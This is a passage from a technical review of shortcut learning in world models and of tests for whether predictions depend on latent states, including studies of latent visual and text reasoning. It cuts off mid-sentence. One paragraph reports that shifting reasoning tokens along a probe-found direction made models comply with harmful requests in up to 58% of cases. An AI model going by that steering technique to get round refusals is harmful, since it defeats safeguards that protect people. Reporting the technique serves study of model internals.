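A bypass arises in a similar way. Training doesn't push a leaky model to write a useful state because the model can satisfy its loss from the history alone, just as the star-and-moon network can satisfy its loss from position without learning shape. Changing the architecture can prevent either shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut. Similarly, a strict world model can't rely on the transcript because it can't read it.

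Unlike a shortcut based on position, which was only accidentally related to shape, this one can keep working when conditions change. Suppose a leaky model learned in one house and now runs in another, with different rooms and furniture. The transcript still records that the agent put the key in a drawer, so a decoder that reads the transcript can still predict the key correctly, even if the latent state is empty. The history contains everything the model has observed, so it is a legitimate basis for prediction in any house.

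Unusual test data can't show whether a model uses its latent state either. Two leaky models could make the same prediction for every possible history even if only one of them used its state. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something inside the model, for example by taking the history away from the decoder or replacing the state.

A bypass is a shortcut only if the model is meant to learn a state. It is a problem for a planner that has to work from the state, but not for a designer who wants only next-step predictions.

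### The path-star task

A shortcut can also be legitimate and still leave the model unable to do the task. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a path-finding problem. The graph is a star with several arms of equal length running out from a start node, and the nodes are labelled with random numbers. A language model receives the start node, a target node at the end of one arm, and all the edges in shuffled order. It has to write out the arm that leads to the target.

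*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example where the start is 29, the target is 2 and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The first step after 29 is the difficult one, because many edges leave that node. The model could find it by working backwards from the target, since 59 leads to 2, 6 leads to 59, and 12 leads to 6, so the path goes to 12 first. After that, every node has only one outgoing edge.

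Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one. To predict 59, it only needs to look up the edge that leaves 6. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the look-up, only the first node after the start still requires a search.

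The loss on that one node gives the model little help in learning the backward search. If any step is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too, so a partly correct search doesn't reduce the loss. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it would face 10,000 combinations and get no sign of progress until it found the right one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training set perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms, the models chose the right arm about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. They then supplied the models with a randomly chosen first node. On most graphs, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target. During training, the models had used the revealed part of the answer as a shortcut and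 had not learned the backward search.

In the path-star task, the look-up is the correct rule for every node after the first, much as the history is a correct basis for prediction in a leaky model. The path-star failure is visible because the look-up can't supply the first node. A leaky decoder can use the history for every prediction, so its predictions don't reveal the failure in this way.

Two changes to training support the explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the target, so that every step was a look-up, even small models learned the task. Replacing the revealed nodes with uninformative tokens also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. On most other graphs, the models couldn't fit the training data.

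Frydenlund disputes part of this account and shows that the task can become learnable with the look-up still available. In one experiment, the query named a random node on the correct arm instead of always the end node. Some training examples then needed only a short search, and the model could build up to longer ones. This was enough for it to learn the original task on small graphs. Training on arms of different lengths also helped. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs easier sub-problems to learn from, and that teacher forcing is harmful because it removes those the later nodes would have provided.

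The evidence for this is good on small graphs, but none of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to more or longer arms. Under settings close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, the random-target method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. It is also still unclear why the model needs the sub-problems. But the result makes it doubtful that removing a shortcut is always necessary. By analogy, a leaky model might learn a useful state while it can still access the history, if some other part of its training required one.

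### The copycat problem

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert to choose the action the expert would choose. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The recorded actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle". A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the action changes. Over 100 steps it would be right 99% of the time, but a car it controlled would never move off.

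The policy doesn't need past actions as an input to do this. It can infer the last action from two successive camera frames, which show how the car has just moved. The observation history therefore makes the shortcut available, and the policy fails to learn how to respond to the light.

Error on held-out recordings won't expose the problem, because copying works there too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the typical pattern as low training and validation loss with poor performance in the environment. The direct test is to run the policy in the environment. Wen and colleagues measured how easily a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the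 prediction error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the imitator.

Their fix uses a second network as an adversary. An encoder turns the recent observations into an embedding, from which the policy predicts the current action. The adversary is trained to predict the previous action from the embedding, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Since the previous and current actions are often the same, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action, so the encoder isn't penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. The full method adds a KL penalty on the embedding, like the one in a VAE.

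In tests on a one-legged hopping robot, training loss was a poor guide to reward. Using the adversary without the KL penalty raised the error on the expert's next action about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but also more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. With the KL penalty, the reward reached 1,086, still well short of the expert's 1,780. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet in experiments with images.

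The copycat problem fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition much better than a bypass does, because the output goes wrong once the policy is in control. The shortcut also runs through the internal summary instead of around it. Wen and colleagues tried a recurrent policy, which has to carry the past in its hidden state, and it did about as well as the ordinary policy or worse. On Walker2d it earned a reward of 190, against the ordinary policy's 592, so having to carry the past this way didn't prevent copying. The KL penalty, even without the adversary, raised the reward above the ordinary policy's in five of the six tasks, and to 962 on Walker2d.

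In five of the six tasks, the ordinary policy with two frames scored higher than a policy with one frame, so removing the history isn't a good general solution either.

### An instruction that contains the answer

The closest of these cases to a bypass is a world model that receives an instruction as an extra input. In *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) built a simulated tabletop with four coloured shapes and instructions such as "move the red block to the left of the blue block". The model reads an image, an action and the instruction, and predicts the coordinates of the two named objects after the action. The researchers use these coordinates to check whether one object is left of, right of, above or below the other.

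The model got the relation right 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the instruction names the relation that the researchers score, so the model could place the objects correctly without working out their positions from the image.

Two tests showed that it was doing this. Wang, Wei and Ling first blanked out the instruction, and accuracy fell to 27%. They then supplied an instruction that named a false relation, and the predicted coordinates followed it 94.5% of the time and the true scene 2.3% of the time. The 27% figure is an average over three training runs, but the false-instruction results come from one.

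The repair has two parts. The new model's predictor never receives the instruction, which goes only to the planner and determines how it scores imagined outcomes. Training also supervises the coordinates that the model reads from the current image. The table gives accuracy on the predicted relation for single runs at medium ambiguity, with two distractors that duplicate other objects.

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
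|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the predictor | 0.895 | 0.262 |
| The same, with supervised reading of the image | 0.934 | 0.621 |
| No instruction, no supervised reading | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| No instruction in the predictor, supervised reading | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Both parts are necessary. With supervised reading alone, the model still depends partly on the instruction. If the instruction is removed without supervised reading, the model reads the scene poorly. This matters for leaky world models because blocking the shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use its latent state.

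The repaired model did not plan better than the simple model with no instruction. The repaired model achieved the requested relation in 29% of trials and the simple model in 30%, compared with 14% for the model with the instruction in its predictor. A planner with the true dynamics achieved it in 71%.

The repair may also have left a different shortcut in place. Wang, Wei and Ling tested a model with supervised reading that had been trained on scenes with two duplicate distractors. When the number of duplicates changed, its accuracy in reading the current scene fell from 86% to near chance, even in scenes with no duplicates, which should have been easier. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut and suggests that supervision taught the model cues specific to its training scenes.

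The researchers looked for the leak in two other environments. On BabyAI, a grid world whose instructions name left or right, the model followed false instructions every time, although a model that saw only the scene reached 86%. On Language-Table, a block-pushing task whose instructions name the objects but not the direction of movement, they found no leak. A weak leak appeared when they added the direction to the instructions. They tested only models they had trained themselves, because they found no public model of this kind.

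A predictor can use either an instruction or the history in a way its designer did not intend, but only the history is reliable evidence about the world. A false instruction changes the predicted scene without changing the real one. An instruction leak is therefore easier to detect than a bypass through the history, because a researcher can give an instruction that contradicts the scene and check which one the prediction matches.

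### Why more data may not help

Training on more samples from a distribution does not penalise a shortcut that works throughout it. Frydenlund's baseline models were trained on 100 million samples, with new graphs generated throughout training, and still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the path-star failure to optimisation under the next-token objective rather than to a shortage of data.

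Data from a different distribution can help if the shortcut fails on it. Wen and colleagues compared their method with DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in situations the imitator has reached. In those situations, repeating the last action is often wrong. With 1,000 expert queries, DAgger's reward on Walker2d was 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. For the tabletop model, Wang, Wei and Ling suggest data in which the instruction doesn't predict the current relation.

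A leaky world model is harder to correct with new data, because its state gives no extra information to a decoder that makes full use of the history, whatever distribution the data come from. Training on new data can favour a useful state only when the decoder lacks access to some of the history. For example, the key may have gone into the drawer before the decoder's context window begins, and the state may have carried that fact forward.

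## How to test whether predictions depend on the latent state

For predictions to depend on the latent state, the encoder has to write useful information into it and the decoder has to read that information. Most tests check only one of these conditions, and a state can hold information that the decoder never uses.

A decoder can also depend on a state that contains no information about the history. Suppose the encoder outputs the same vector after every history, and the decoder has learned to add that vector to its own calculations. Setting the vector to zero may then ruin the predictions. A test should therefore check that the predictions change in the way the state's content implies, not just that they change when the state does.

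### Tracing the paths

The easiest test is to list everything the decoder receives and trace each input back to the history. Inputs that bypass the latent state include a transcript in the context window and, less obviously, the previous video segment that PAN's decoder receives. In a transformer, information from the history may also reach the answer through an intermediate position, even if the answer can't attend to the history directly.

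A model with no side route is strict, so its accuracy is evidence about its state. A side route makes a bypass possible, but the decoder may not use it. A researcher can check the tracing by changing the history while holding the state fixed. A strict model's prediction must stay exactly the same, so any change means the researcher missed a side route.

### Measuring what the encoder writes

In a VAE, the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior is available for every input. If it is zero for all of them, the encoder has written nothing and no further test is necessary. A positive value is harder to interpret. For a one-dimensional Gaussian encoder with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a standard Gaussian prior,

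$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

An encoder that outputs $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ for every sentence has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, yet its latent carries no information about the sentence. Mutual information excludes this kind of divergence. In one of the text VAEs trained on Yelp reviews, it made up nearly all of the KL term.

Positive mutual information doesn't show that the decoder uses the state, because the calculation involves only the encoder. Training with the ordinary ELBO discourages the encoder from storing information that the decoder doesn't use, since that information adds to the KL penalty without improving reconstruction. This penalty is absent in a leaky world model with no KL term, and in DreamerV3 when the KL is below the threshold at which the model turns the term off.

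Mutual information is also awkward for deterministic encoders that output continuous vectors. If every history produces a slightly different vector, the vector formally identifies the history, even when the differences are too small for any decoder to use. Researchers therefore often compare the vectors of different examples by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. High similarity across examples suggests that the vectors store little about the history, but doesn't prove it. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, yet a decoder can distinguish them perfectly by the sign of the second number.

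A probe tests whether the latent state encodes a particular fact. The researcher freezes the model, collects its latent states, and trains a small classifier on them to predict something known about each history, such as which drawer holds the key. With eight equally likely drawers, guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. If the probe reaches 90% on histories it wasn't trained on, the states encode information about which drawer holds the key. When the state is text, the researcher can score its statements directly, as Gao and colleagues did with F1.

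A successful probe shows that the state contains the fact in a form the probe can extract, but the decoder may not use it. Facts that are plain in the input often remain in the state by accident, so a sensible control is to train the same probe on states from an untrained encoder. A failed probe shows even less, because the state may store the fact in a form that this probe can't extract. For example, a state that contains the two bits $a$ and "$a$ differs from $b$" determines $b$ completely, but no linear classifier can recover $b$ from it.

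### Changing the state

A researcher has to intervene on the state to find out whether the decoder reads it. In a swap, the decoder gets one example's history and the state from another example, the donor. For instance, the key might be in the top drawer in the history but in the bottom drawer in the donor state. If the decoder then predicts that the top drawer is empty, it is using the donor state's content. Wang, Wei and Ling tested the tabletop world model in the same way with false instructions.

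A prediction may stay the same after a swap because the decoder ignores the state, because the encoder produced nearly identical states for the two examples, or because the examples agree on the fact in question. A swap is therefore most informative between examples that differ in one known fact, after a probe has confirmed that their states differ in it too. In a leaky model, the swapped state conflicts with the history, so an unchanged prediction shows only that the decoder relies on the history rather than the state when it has both. It might still use the state if the history were missing.

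Replacing the state with noise or a constant is simpler than swapping in a state from another example. If accuracy stays the same after even one uninformative replacement, the state's original content wasn't necessary for that accuracy. If accuracy falls, the cause could be lost information or an input unlike those used to train the decoder. A vector of zeros, for example, can be very far from every real state. The average state, noise with the same mean and variance as real states, and a state from another example are all less extreme replacements. If zeros cause a large drop in accuracy but swaps between clearly different states don't, the drop has little to do with the state's content.

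Accuracy can understate how much predictions depend on the latent state. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and replacing the latent state turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate, the share of answers that change, is 20%. The flip rate can overstate dependence, because a model that is nearly undecided between two answers may change its answer after any disturbance.

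### Taking the history away

The researcher can instead keep the state intact and hide the history from the decoder. If the predictions remain good, the state holds enough information and the decoder can read it, though the decoder may not rely on the state when the history is available. If the predictions are bad, the state may lack information, or the decoder may fail because it always had the history in training.

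Two tests can resolve this. The first is to train a new decoder on the frozen states alone. If it predicts well, the states contained the information and the old decoder couldn't use it without the history. The second is to delete only the line of the transcript that mentions the key, which keeps the input close to the decoder's training data. If the decoder still predicts the key's location correctly, but gets it wrong when given a state from an example where the key is in a different drawer, it must be reading the state.

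A rollout checks whether the latent state retains information over many updates, which one-step tests can't do. The encoder reads the history once, the researcher discards it, and the transition model updates the state through the corridor and back to the desk. The decoder can predict the key correctly at the end only if the state contained information about it at the start and every update kept that information. The test works only if the decoder can't read a growing record of its own predictions, because it could use that record to bypass the state.

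A rollout can fail because the encoder left the key out of the latent state or because the transition model lost it at a later step. To tell which happened, the researcher can encode the true history afresh at each step and compare the resulting states with the ones the transition model carried forward. If only the fresh states support the right prediction, the transition model lost the key.

### Dependency measures for time series

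Gradients can measure how much a decoder uses the latent state, without replacing that state. *A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion* (Li, Cheng and van der Schaar, 2024) uses them to divide the responsibility for each prediction among the decoder's inputs. In the models studied, a VAE compresses a whole time series into a latent variable $z$, and a diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise step by step, learns the distribution of $z$. The decoder then produces the series one observation at a time from $z$ and the preceding observations, which makes the decoder leaky.

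Write $x_0$ for $z$, and let $r_t$ be the internal vector from which the decoder $f$ predicts observation $x_t$. Let $\tilde r_t$ be the same vector when every input is zero. The method scales all the inputs up together from zero to their real values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change along the way. For input $j$, with components $k$, this contribution is

$$c_{t,j} = \sum_k x_{j,k} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j,k}}(s x_0, \dots, s x_{t-1})\, ds,$$

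and its dependency measure is

$$m_{t,j} = \frac{\langle r_t - \tilde r_t,\; c_{t,j} \rangle}{\lVert r_t - \tilde r_t \rVert^2}.$$

The contributions add up to $r_t - \tilde r_t$, so the measures add up to one. If $r_t$ is a single number, and the latent contributes 1 to the difference and the last observation contributes 4, their measures are 0.2 and 0.8. If the latent contributes −1 and the observation 5, the measures are −0.25 and 1.25. A negative measure means that the input's contribution opposed the overall change.

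Li, Cheng and van der Schaar trained latent diffusion models on the first 12 hours of records from two hospital datasets and averaged the measures over 500 series. The latent's share fell towards zero almost exponentially as the series went on. They interpret this decline as posterior collapse.

Some of this decline results from how the measure is defined. When the decoder predicts the first observation, the latent is its only input, so the latent's share is exactly one. With $t$ inputs, an equal division would give the latent $1/t$. Li, Cheng and van der Schaar found a faster decline than that. But a useful latent can also lose influence over time, as the coin's identity did in the two-coin example.

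They also trained models on series whose time steps they had shuffled. The decoder still relied heavily on the preceding observations, though their order no longer meant anything, which they call a "dependency illusion". That name may be too harsh, because shuffling a patient's heart rates removes the trend, but the earlier values still show whether the patient's heart rate is generally high or low. That would justify using the earlier values, but not giving the most recent one special weight.

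Dependency measures show whether the decoder responds to the latent, but not what the latent contains. A latent that is the same nonzero vector for every series can still receive a large share. The result also depends on using zero as the reference input, which may be unrealistic for some data.

### Latent reasoning about images

Several recent language models do part of their reasoning in latent tokens, continuous vectors that the model produces between the question and the answer in place of written steps. These models are leaky because the answer can usually attend to the question as well as to the latent tokens. Researchers have applied most of the tests above to them.

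In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images: LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR. Each model interrupts its written output to produce a short block of latent tokens by feeding its hidden state back as the next input. Training pushes these tokens towards reference vectors, which the researchers call oracle latents. For LanteRn, LVR and Monet, the oracle latents come mainly from a crop of the image region relevant to the question.

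The researchers replaced the models' own latents with latents from a crop of an unrelated image, with random noise, or with zeros. In two other conditions, they made the models skip the latent block entirely or supplied the oracle latents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on VisCoT, a dataset of questions about images in which the relevant region is marked. For LanteRn and Monet, it includes versions from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL).

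| Latents supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn before RL | LanteRn after RL | Monet before RL | Monet after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Oracle | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| Unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |

For every model, at least one uninformative replacement leaves accuracy about the same or raises it. Viveiros and colleagues ran paired significance tests on VisCoT and two other benchmarks, BLINK and V*. In each of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one replacement did not significantly lower accuracy. The tests could have missed small effects on BLINK and V*, which contributed only 265 and 191 questions, but VisCoT contributed 3,000. Some individual replacements caused significant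 losses. For example, ILVR lost 2.9 points with zeros, but it gained 1.3 with latents from an unrelated crop.

Monet before RL shows how unnatural replacements can mislead. Its accuracy falls from 76% to 41% with zeros, which would suggest strong dependence on the latents if it were the only test, but the model scores 75% with latents from the wrong image and 78% with none. The pattern is even clearer on GQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. Monet's accuracy there falls from 70.2% to 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latents, but only to 69.8% with latents from an unrelated crop. On this benchmark the model needs a block of latents that looks normal, but the block's contents make almost no difference.

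On GQA, ILVR produced latents for only 1.1% of the questions, so there was almost nothing to replace. Its constant score of 83.9% under every replacement therefore doesn't show that its answers are independent of its latents. Monet after RL sometimes stopped before giving an answer in the required format when its latents were altered. A simple scoring script would have counted this as an error, so Viveiros and colleagues prompted the model to complete its answer.

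They also measured the share of the answer's attention that goes to the latents. In the three models they checked, the average ranged from 0.24% for LanteRn to 1.84% for LVR. When they replaced the latents with zeros, which contain no information, the share rose in all three models, reaching 1.43% for LanteRn. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to whether the decoder gets information from a state.

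Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached similar results for Monet and for Mirage, a model that compresses image features into a few latents. They set all of Monet's latents to one fixed vector. Its accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K, which uses high-resolution images, and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. They tested both training stages of Mirage on a task that requires planning a route around obstacles:

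| Mirage's latents | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One fixed vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Its own plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values close to zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

Replacing the latents with near-zero values made the model repeat itself, which lowered the stage 2 score by 41.5 points, more than half its value. Replacing them with pure noise that had the same mean and spread as real latents lowered the score by less than one point. The noise contains no more information than the near-zero values, so lost content can't explain the 41.5-point drop.

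For comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe the imagined image in words. When another language model rewrote these descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. The written reasoning clearly affects the answer. But rewriting text to mislead is a much more targeted intervention than using a fixed vector, so the contrast exaggerates the difference between words and latents.

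#### Whether the latents contain anything

These interventions don't show whether the latents contain little information or the model doesn't use the information they contain. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same image regions and gave Monet its latents without the image. Monet scored 76.67% with the image, but without it did worse than models guessing from the question alone. This suggests that the latents hold little visual information, although the question set is small and Monet may be unable to use latents when the image is missing.

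Both groups found that a model produces very similar latents for different questions. Viveiros and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.82 to 0.98 between different questions' latents. They also ranked the oracle latents of 300 questions by similarity to each generated block, and the matching question's latents came first at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. High similarity alone is weak evidence, because in a set of puzzles they built, the oracle latents had an average similarity of 0.90 and still allowed a model to answer 86% of the questions.

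Those puzzles use Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape and a rotated copy, and has to pick the option that applies the same rotation to a new shape. The oracle latents come from a picture of the new shape after rotation, which isn't in the input. LanteRn, retrained on 4,000 of these puzzles, separates the two failures well:

| Latents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
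| From an unrelated puzzle | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The decoder has learned to use the latents, since it does very well with the right ones and poorly with the wrong ones. But the model can't produce the right latents itself. A version trained with uninformative placeholders instead of latents scored 34%, so the model's own latents added nothing to its accuracy.

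The researchers' explanation is that the decoder ignores the latents in the original setting because they only repeat part of the image, so it gains little from learning to use them. A second experiment supports this. They retrained LanteRn on its usual questions with the relevant part of the image masked, so that only the oracle latents contained it. This version scored 75% with oracle latents, 61% with latents from an unrelated crop and 59% with noise. A version trained on unmasked images scored between 78% and 80% with each of the three. A decoder likewise gains little from learning to use a state computed from a history it already has.

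### Latent reasoning in text

The results for text are less uniform. Most concern Coconut, which trains a language model to reason by feeding its hidden states back as inputs instead of writing out its steps. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, to reason either in words or with five Coconut latents. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge.

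| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with latents, before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

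Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latents are placeholders. The accuracies support this, but the flip rates are less clear-cut. Falcon changed 23.1% of its answers and lost only 3.4 points of accuracy, so most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The latents evidently affect the output, but not in a way that reliably helps answer the question. The test also isn't very favourable to latent reasoning, because the models learned to use latents on logic problems and the swaps were on knowledge questions.

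In a second test, the researchers used a probe to find a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then shifted the reasoning tokens along it to make the model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3, this worked in 50% of cases for written reasoning and 5% for latents. The rates were 58% and 0% in Llama 2, but 12% and 10% in Qwen. Written reasoning usually has many more tokens to shift than the five latents, which might explain some of the gap. The test also measures control over whether the model refuses, not over its reasoning.

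#### Changing one step at a time

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found more dependence on the latent state. They studied Coconut and CODI, which trains a model's latents to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. Each model produced six latents. The researchers set one to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the final answer changed.

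Removing a step changed 10% to 20% or more of several models' answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and larger base models were less sensitive than smaller ones. The effect also varied by step and was often largest for steps in the middle.

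Zeroing one latent can overstate its importance, because a zero vector is an unnatural input and the damage spreads to later steps. It can also understate the importance of the whole block if the other five latents contain the same information. Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge the risk from unnatural inputs and tried five alternatives to zeros on CODI with a small Llama model, including the average latent and the real latent with added noise. The pattern across steps was similar, but the weaker and noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers. So the evidence is stronger for the relative importance of the steps than for the absolute flip rates.

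They also stopped the latent reasoning early and read out an answer after each step. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved questions levelled off after the first few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept growing up to the sixth step. This fits the idea that mathematics needs more latent computation. But they count a question as solved once the model answers it correctly, even if its next answer is wrong, so the curve can never fall. Some of the growth may therefore come from answers that change back and forth.

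In a third experiment, which used yes-or-no questions, the model's output probabilities strongly favoured one answer from early on, while a probe of the latents gave both answers similar probabilities until the last step. Li, Bai and colleagues take this to mean that the latents keep the alternative available even after the output probabilities favour one answer. That is possible, but a probe that couldn't extract the answer would give the same result.

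#### Strong claims and small effects

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that latents contain real reasoning steps in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They tested Coconut and CODI on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map from the latents to the hidden states of a model reasoning in words raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. When they passed the latents through the model's own output layer, the top word matched the written step 38% of the time. These results suggest that the latents contain relevant information. However, hidden states often share a large common component, so a map that always output their average might also score well on cosine similarity.

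Their interventions give a more modest picture than their conclusions:

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latents | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Transplant latents from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Turn an early latent towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early latent along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
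| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing every latent leaves 89.3% of the answers unchanged, and keeping the first one reduces the changes by only two percentage points. This doesn't fit well with Chang and colleagues' description of the early latents as "critical causal hubs". They also argue that the transplants transfer a reasoning plan from one problem to another, citing a directional score of 48.3%. If that score is the share of cases in which the answer moved towards the donor's, it is about what we would expect by chance.

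The targeted edits have larger effects, which shows that the decoder responds to changes in the latents in some directions. However, the gradient edit uses the model's derivatives to find a change that favours the correct answer, and a decoder can be sensitive to such a change even if the latents it normally receives contain nothing useful. The edits therefore show that changing the latents can steer the model, but they don't establish that the model reasons through them.

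Chang and colleagues also used their findings to edit the models without retraining, which raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Some of this gain may not be real. For Coconut on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the accuracies they list for tuning the edits are identical to those they report as test results, so the edits may be partly fitted to the test questions.

### Why the results differ

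The text studies report similar numbers but interpret them differently. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping Coconut's latents changed 8% to 23% of answers, and they call the latents placeholders. Li, Bai and colleagues found similar rates on GSM8K but call the latent steps causally functional. The image studies mostly report accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers change, so they may miss effects of this size. Their results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from the latents' content than against any influence at all.

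The task accounts for some of the remaining difference. Li, Bai and colleagues used the same methods and intervention on both datasets and found more dependence on the latents in arithmetic than in everyday knowledge. Viveiros and colleagues cite a similar result from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who found that removing latents made no difference on logic problems but mattered more in mathematics. This is plausibly because a word problem has intermediate results that the question doesn't state, whereas a model can often answer a knowledge question directly. Similarly, in the masked-image and Tetris experiments, LanteRn learned during training to use its latents once they supplied information that the image didn't.

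Sensitivity also falls as the base model gets stronger. A stronger model may need the latents less because it can work out more of the answer from the question alone, but none of the studies tests this explanation directly.

The choice of intervention affects the result most. Monet and Mirage can appear completely dependent on their latents or completely unaffected by them, depending on whether the replacement is zeros or something closer to a normal latent. In Chang and colleagues' results, the share of changed answers ranges from 2.5% to 24.1%. Removing the latents changed four times as many answers as substituting another problem's latents, so most of the effect of removal probably comes from the missing computation or the unfamiliar format, not from the loss of information about that problem. Alternatively, the latents of different problems may have been too similar for swapping them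 to change much, in which case they held little information about the particular problem.

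## Removing the history from the predictor: world models with text states

A designer can rule out a bypass by keeping the history away from the decoder, as PlaNet does for camera images. World models built from language models usually keep the history as an input. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, defines a language world model as one that predicts the next observation from the full interaction history and the current action. *From Word to World* (2025) likewise treats the environment as one side of a long conversation, which the model continues. These models have no latent state to bypass, so a planner has no summary to use instead of the history.

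Gao and colleagues built a language model that writes its latent state as text and then predicts from that text alone. They argue that, under this strict mediation, accurate predictions are evidence of a good state and long rollouts are more stable. They tested the design on text games.

### One model, three prompts

A single language model performs all three stages, with the same weights but a different prompt for each. The encoding prompt contains the history, and the model outputs the current state as a list of facts, such as in(key, drawer) or at(P, study), where P is the player. The transition prompt contains that list and an action, and the model outputs the updated list. The decoding prompt contains the updated list and the action, and the model outputs the text that the player will see. Only the encoding prompt includes the history, so if the model leaves the key out of the first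 list, the later stages can't look it up.

The encoder also doesn't see the next action. It has to write a state that works whether the player opens the drawer or walks out of the room, so it can't simply write down the next observation.

A text state can grow when there is more to record, and a researcher can read it. In principle it could be any text, but in their main experiments Gao and colleagues allowed only a fixed list of predicates matching those in the game simulators, so that they could check states against the simulators' facts. By fixing the list, they also told the model which kinds of fact matter, which a designer may not know in a less artificial environment.

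### Why gradients stop at a written state

In a VAE with a Gaussian latent, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the latent is $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. A small change in $\mu$ produces a small change in $z$, and so in the decoder's error, which lets training compute how to adjust the encoder to reduce that error.

Sampled text doesn't change smoothly with the encoder's weights. Suppose a small change to the weights raises the probability of "drawer" from 0.60 to 0.61. The sampled word will nearly always be the same as before, so the decoder receives the same input and makes the same error. The ordinary gradient through the sampled text therefore carries no signal that "drawer" was a good word to write.

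Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for each sampled text. Gao and colleagues start from GRPO, a method that samples several responses to one prompt and compares them. As *LEAF* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response $i$ is

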